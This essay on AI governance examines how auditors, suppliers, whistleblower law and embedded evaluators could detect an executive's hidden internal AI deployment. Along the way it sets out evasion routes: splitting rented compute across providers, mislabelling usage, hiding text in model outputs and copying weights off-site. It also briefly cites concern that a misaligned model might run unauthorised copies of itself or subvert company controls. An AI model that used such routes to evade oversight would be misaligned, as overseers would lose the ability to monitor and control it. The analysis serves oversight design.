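Network traffic may be a better guide to hidden inference, because the helpers have to receive the model's answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every data cable that connects a cluster to the outside world and recording hashes of everything that passes. An auditor could later choose a hash and require the company to send the original data to a secure facility, which would check it without revealing its contents. If the company couldn't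 link the data to a declared use, the auditor would have a lead to investigate.

The design is at an early stage. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Text is also hard to catch because it takes up very little space. At four bytes per token, 78,000 tokens a second would be about 0.3 megabytes a second, and much less if the agents sent only their conclusions. An auditor who sampled traffic by volume would mostly select large files, so she would need to sample by message or have software match every outgoing message to an inventory entry. The helpers might also hide text inside a registered model's answers, which is another reason to check those answers token by token.

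### Evidence from suppliers

The auditor needs some figures that the executive did not produce, most importantly A, the number of accelerator-hours available. If the 500 accelerators were never on the company's list of machines, the balance for the remaining 99,500 would show no discrepancy.

The auditor can also detect this from the purchase records used in random inspections, and chip sellers hold their own copies. The auditor can add up the accelerators the company bought, subtract those it sold, returned or scrapped, and compare the result with the number on site. This check has almost no measurement error because accelerators can be counted. Assuming a price of $30,000 each, the missing 500 would have cost $15 million, and somebody would have had to approve that purchase.

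For rented machines, the auditor can ask the cloud provider for usage records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits in which a provider works out each customer's computing use from its allocation logs, then checks the total against the accelerator-hours it billed. The proposal concerns export controls, but the same records would also help enforce a transparency rule. The provider should send them directly to the auditor, as banks do when they confirm a company's balance to its financial auditors, so that the executive can't remove entries.

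Electricity suppliers also hold meter readings. If each accelerator needs one kilowatt, including cooling, the hidden project draws 500 kilowatts. A site that draws 100 megawatts could easily use that much extra power for cooling on a warm afternoon, but the same load would stand out clearly in a small building that the company describes as an office. The readings are therefore most useful for finding a separate site, where the company's own sensors would be no help.

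### False labels, rented machines and moved weights

The balance doesn't detect hours declared under the wrong use, because the total still adds up. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that says 80% of its computing power goes to inference and 20% to training, when the whole facility is being used for one training run. An executive could do the same on a smaller scale by recording the 360,000 hours as research.

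An executive could hide other uses under the label "research", because nobody knows in advance how long an experiment should take and many legitimate experiments produce nothing. The auditor can ask what each large project left behind, such as saved variants, test results or code. If chips declared as "training" are running inference, a detector like Gargiulo and Kulp's could reveal the mismatch. A careful executive would instead call the project "model evaluation", which also consists mostly of inference, so the auditor would have to check the instructions given to the model and who received its answers.

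If the helpers rented machines elsewhere, the project would not appear in the company's balance. They could rent 100 accelerators from each of five providers, so that no provider supplied more than 72,000 accelerator-hours a month. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests auditing only large customers to limit the intrusion, but warns that providers would need to share information because customers could split their work among them. Even then, the contracts might be in the name of an affiliate or a friend's company. The auditor could trace the $720,000 a month through the developer's accounts if the developer was paying, but not if the executive paid privately.

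The project would still need the weights, but copying them uses no accelerator-hours, so the balance wouldn't change. A two-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could transfer it in 27 minutes. On clusters that don't serve customers, limiting outgoing data to one megabyte a second would lengthen the transfer to 23 days. Security staff would have more time to notice the transfer, though someone could still carry out a drive.

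Compute accounting is therefore most useful against a project that runs on the company's own machines. It could force an executive to move the project elsewhere, which would require renting or buying machines and taking a copy of the weights. Both steps give auditors new chances to detect the project, but an auditor who looked only at the company's accelerator-hours would miss them.

### Publishing the internal share of inference

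Charnock and colleagues want developers to report each month what share of their inference is internal, which they could measure in operations, accelerator-hours or tokens. This would give outsiders one of the figures they need for the comparison. It could also help them judge how capable the internal models are, since a model often performs better with more computing power per task. A rising share could suggest that the company is automating more of its research.

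The reported share of internal use would be much less useful for finding a hidden project. The executive would leave the project out of the figure, and a percentage can't be used in the balance unless the company also discloses its total accelerator-hours. The unit also matters, because a small public model can generate far more tokens per accelerator-hour than a large internal one. A company that counted tokens could therefore report a low internal share while most of its machines ran internal models.

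Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that disclosing how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to competitors. A visible shift towards internal use might also push rivals to speed up their own research. They suggest publishing only summaries and sharing the figures in confidence, as with other sensitive details.

The objection is a good reason not to publish the whole balance, but an auditor could see every term in confidence and publish only the unexplained share and its error, for example "0.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.1%". Competitors would learn almost nothing from that. Employees would learn that about 360,000 hours were unaccounted for and could ask where they went. Employees would also have to trust the auditor, so the executive should not appoint her.

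## Checks that executives do not control

At most companies, executives have a say in appointing nearly everyone who could check on them. As a result, they can bypass controls they command, a problem financial auditors call management override. A company may require two signatures on every large payment, but a chief executive can tell both signatories to sign. The control still works on everyone else, so an auditor who tested ordinary payments would find nothing wrong.

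Auditing standards require auditors to assume this risk exists at every company, however honest its managers seem. Auditors have to test manual entries in the accounts, especially odd ones made near the end of a reporting period. They compare past estimates with what later happened, to see whether the errors tend to favour management. They also examine the business purpose of any large transaction outside the company's normal operations, and they vary their tests so that managers can't prepare for them.

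An auditor at an AI company could do the same work on different records. She would examine manual changes to logs and access lists instead of manual accounting entries. She would also check estimates, including those of utilisation and idle time in the compute balance, where a small bias could hide the whole project. A lease of 500 accelerators to a new subsidiary would count as an unusual transaction.

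### Controls that an executive could override

At the imaginary company, the executive behind the hidden project could override most of the controls that might expose it.

| Control | How the executive could override it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| The security chief investigates unusual copies of the weights | Dismiss her, or give the case to someone else | The board has to hear from her before she leaves |
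| Servers log every use of a model | Grant the project an exemption | A second approver whom the executive can't dismiss, and a notice to all staff |
| A key service releases weights only to approved servers | Tell the administrator to approve another server | Key custodians who answer to the board |
| A registrar keeps the deployment inventory | Appoint a loyal registrar | The board appoints the registrar for a fixed term |
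| An outside auditor checks the company | Choose a lenient firm, narrow its task or cut its fee | Independent directors or a regulator choose the firm and set the fee |

Nobody who can run a model should also be able to erase the evidence of having run it. In an attested serving system, the people who release keys should therefore report to someone other than the boss of the people who run the machines, such as a committee of independent directors. An outside company could hold the logs under a contract that the executive can't end alone. The executive would then need help from people in two organisations, and would have no control over careers in at least one of them. The arrangement costs money and slows the company down, since someone from each group has to be on call at night.

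A company needs to be able to dismiss a security chief who is bad at the job, but a rule can make the dismissal conspicuous. Public companies in the United States already have to disclose a change of auditor, and the former auditor has to say whether it agrees with the company's account of the change. An AI developer could require similar statements from both sides when its security chief, registrar or a key custodian leaves the role, and send both statements to the board.

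Reporting to the board achieves little if the executive controls the board. A founder with most of the votes can replace directors who ask unwelcome questions. In that case, the reports should also go to a regulator with enough staff to act on them. California has one science adviser reading the summaries it receives. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

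#### Telling staff about exemptions

Software could automatically notify every employee when someone switches off a control. The notice would give the project's code name, the type of control, the approver and the date the exemption ends, but leave out technical details that would help an intruder. The software should send it before the exemption takes effect, so that the executive can't postpone the notice indefinitely.

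If each of the 5,000 employees has a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing that a particular notice makes no sense and asking about it, the chance that at least one of them asks is over 99%. If each employee's chance is 1 in 10,000, the chance that anyone asks falls to 39%. The true chance may be closer to 39% at a company that sends forty notices a week, because people would stop reading them. To reduce the number of notices, the company could put routine exemptions in a weekly summary and send separate notices only for helpful-only models, unreleased weights and projects that an executive sponsors.

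An executive might rely on an exemption granted before the rule began, so the company should announce all existing exemptions when it introduces the notices and give each one an end date.

### Audits under state law

Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028 under SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. These audits are the first of their kind in any US state, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which also covers transparency reports and summaries of the risks from internal use.

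The auditor might be able to search for a hidden model, but the law doesn't clearly require her to. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly gives her "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. As in California, a developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. She could argue that she can't judge either without a full list of machines and a chance to inspect some of them. The executive could reply that "materials" means documents, and that the company has already given her all the relevant ones. The audit provisions don't mention unannounced inspections or private interviews with staff.

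The developer may also make her work on its premises and restrict what she copies or writes down. These restrictions are reasonable protection against theft, but they make it harder to compare the inventory with records such as a cloud provider's bills. Her report has to describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so a careful reader could tell whether she looked for missing deployments or only checked the declared ones, unless the developer redacted that part.

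The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the law doesn't specify who at the company chooses the auditor, and nothing in the audit provisions stops the developer from hiring someone more agreeable the following year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and recover the cost from the companies. The engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly already requires large developers to share the cost of administering the law, so the state would have a way to collect the money.

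The company also decides what to redact before it publishes the audit report and sends it to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. However, the law exempts unredacted reports that the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. If the auditor found the hidden project, the executive could try to redact that finding as a trade secret. The company would have to describe and justify the redaction in the published version, but only as far as it could without revealing the secret.

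#### California's register of auditors

California has started by regulating the auditors. A law completed in September requires the state to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, auditors must register before conducting any audit the law covers. They may not have a relationship with the company they audit that could reasonably impair their independence. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and auditing firms may not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff.

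An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for twelve months after the audit. The digest of the final law mentions a ban only while the auditor is working on the audit. An executive could still reward a lenient auditor with a job later, provided nobody negotiated it during that time.

Registration makes it possible to remove a bad auditor from the market, but it doesn't give auditors the right to enter a data centre. An auditor's right to search for undeclared models depends on her contract or on another law. California's governor has also signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined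 its audits as checks of "an AI system or model" against state law or a safety standard. An audit defined that way starts with a model somebody has already identified, so it is better suited to testing safety than to finding undeclared models.

Federal legislators have circulated a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Auditors would then risk losing their licences if they were lenient. But according to DLA Piper's summary, developers would hire the auditors, so an executive might still influence the choice.

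### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, which had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, was the first to receive "employee-like access". The stated aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

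According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted content.

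This is probably the best position any outsider currently has for finding an undeclared deployment. A METR employee who comes across an unfamiliar model can investigate it as a colleague would. But an executive who hid a project from the company's risk team would also hide it from evaluators who see only what that team sees. To detect more than the staff can, evaluators would need powers that most staff lack, such as choosing machines at random and checking which model each one is running.

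METR is also not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first two restrictions are reasonable, but an executive could exploit either one to hide a project, by recording it as a customer's or by putting a lawyer in charge of it. Evaluators could confirm that a customer exists and is paying without reading its data.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, in the lowest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in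 an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An Accenture team might still do honest work, but an executive would have more ways to pressure it than to pressure METR.

#### OpenAI's narrower terms

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, though it is OpenAI's largest of its kind. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but the assessment would not cover a hidden model variant made outside it.

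Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has a broader task. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI assessing claims, including one that models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. For the first stage, though, OpenAI provides "selected" models and training records, so Apollo might never see those from an unlisted deployment.

The terms for publishing what staff say are a bigger obstacle. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that ten people were running an unlisted model and OpenAI wouldn't attest to it, Apollo would need other evidence to publish the claim. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to attest to something and explain how this limited its conclusions, which might prompt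 readers to ask what OpenAI wouldn't confirm.

In September, before the agreement, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. It said that outsiders can't judge by testing a finished model whether a company's monitors "cover all deployments". Apollo worried that a misaligned model might start running copies of itself without permission. An auditor would look for those copies in much the same way as for an executive's secret project, by searching the company's machines for undeclared models. Companies could therefore allow the search without conceding that they suspect their own leaders.

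The White House accord, which leading AI companies signed in late September, is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can keep that pledge without letting anyone search the company. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's November agreements satisfy the accord. If they do, a company can honour the accord by showing assessors one training run and a selection of models.

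### Making executives sign for the inventory

An executive who leaves the paperwork to others can blame them when an entry is missing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, removed much of that excuse in financial reporting. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to certify personally that, to their knowledge, its periodic reports contain no material falsehood. They must also take responsibility for the company's internal controls over reporting. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime.

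A transparency rule could require a similar statement every quarter from each executive with authority over weights or computing power. The executive would certify that the inventory was complete as far as she knew after reasonable inquiry, and that she had asked nobody to leave anything out. The statement should also cover affiliates, so that she couldn't sign truthfully after moving the project to a subsidiary.

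With the signature, a prosecutor could build a case by showing that the executive knew about the hidden model and signed anyway. Otherwise, she might have to show that a secret political campaign broke some other law. Certification also tends to spread, because a chief executive who has to sign will want her department heads to sign for their own parts. Any department head who knows about a hidden model then has to be honest about it or lie in writing.

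The words "to my knowledge" weaken the certificate because they give executives a reason to avoid finding out about violations, which is why the duty to inquire matters. The financial precedent offers only limited support for certificates. The 2002 Act also created a regulator for auditors and gave audit committees more responsibility, so it is hard to know how much of any improvement in company accounts came from the signatures. An executive who is already planning a serious crime will probably sign a false certificate, so the requirement is more useful against a colleague who suspects something and would prefer not to know.

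### Who is protected for reporting a hidden project

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, though the Office of the Governor of California (2025) describes the law as protecting "whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks". Illinois adopted the same protections. Under the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, such an employee may report a concern if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act.

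The first ground would rarely apply to the hidden project. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by a model, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. A plan to manipulate an election wouldn't normally qualify.

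The second ground is much more promising. If the Act also required a complete deployment inventory, leaving out a model would violate the Act, and an employee could report the omission without knowing what the model was for.

The protection should also cover support staff and employees of subsidiaries. Illinois preserves other employees' rights under its general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

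Remedies differ too. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, California lets covered employees sue over retaliation and seek a court order and their legal fees. An employee who has lost her salary and a large shareholding may need those remedies more than a state fine against the company.

#### Where a report goes

Large developers in Illinois will need an anonymous internal reporting channel that gives the employee who made a report monthly updates. Directors and officers will see the reports every quarter, except those that accuse them. This exclusion is essential, though a loyal colleague could still pass the report on to the accused. Anonymity also protects employees less in a small team. If only ten people know a fact, the executive has ten suspects, and asking for details to "help the investigation" may narrow the list further. A technician's report about an unlisted model would be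 much harder to trace, because dozens of people might have seen the model.

Employees may also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. This list leaves out embedded evaluators, which may already matter. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If so, evaluators who depend on staff for leads would lose those leads, whichever side is telling the truth. A transparency rule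 should therefore name evaluators and auditors among the people staff may lawfully talk to.

Contracts can also silence people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign exit paperwork that contained a secret ban on criticising the company, although he stood to lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI changed the policy after the story became public, and he kept his shares. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, he and the policy writer Dean Ball argued for whistleblower protections like those in California's vetoed SB 1047, and for requiring companies to disclose capabilities, training goals and safety cases. The host, Nathan Labenz, liked the proposals but doubted that companies would consistently follow them in good faith, and also wanted mandatory outside testing.

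### Would a powerful executive simply ignore the rule?

One objection to disclosure law is that it burdens honest companies but doesn't restrain dangerous ones. Someone who expects to control a government won't worry about a fine of $3 million, the most Illinois can impose for a repeat violation.

The objection assumes that the executive already has the power she is seeking. While she is acquiring it, she depends on people who do obey the law. A clear duty gives those people something simple to check and report. It also creates jobs, such as registrar, key custodian and auditor, and she has to deceive or recruit the people who hold them.

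In the earlier example of the simple leak model, ten helpers and forty unwitting support staff had a 45% chance of exposing the project within two years, with each support worker having a 0.5% chance per year. If a clear duty to speak up raised that 0.5% to 2%, the chance of exposure would rise to 84%. Adding ten people in checking roles, each with the same 2% chance, would raise it to 89%. The 2% is a guess, but most of the gain comes from making existing staff more likely to speak up, which costs less than hiring new inspectors.

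In a post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo predicts that the heads of a secret AGI project would bring in the White House even if their motives were bad, because this would protect them against whistleblowers. If they kept the President in the dark, a whistleblower might alarm him into shutting the project down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and had to be kept from China, he would first think "Traitor!" The White House could then help discredit the whistleblower, and Kokotajlo doubts that other parts of the government could stop the project without the President's approval.

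Honest employees might then keep quiet because they thought that was right. If all sixty people in the example believed they were protecting a national secret, and each had only a 0.1% chance per year of speaking, the chance of exposure within two years would fall to 11%. The law would also help them less. Illinois excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a report to a federal authority could end up with the people who had approved the project.

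A rule can reduce this danger if it takes effect before any such alliance forms. It could require the company to record its government contracts, and require a legislative committee, as well as the agency, to confirm that each one is real. State officials and courts would provide further checks that the White House doesn't control. But if the President, the agency and the company's leaders all insisted that the project was lawful and secret, a registrar with an incomplete inventory would have very little chance of stopping it.

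An annual audit won't catch a project that achieves its purpose in six weeks, though an exemption notice might. If AI agents replaced the support staff, executives would have few people left to deceive, so the company would need to keep people in some of those jobs, even where a model could do them more cheaply.
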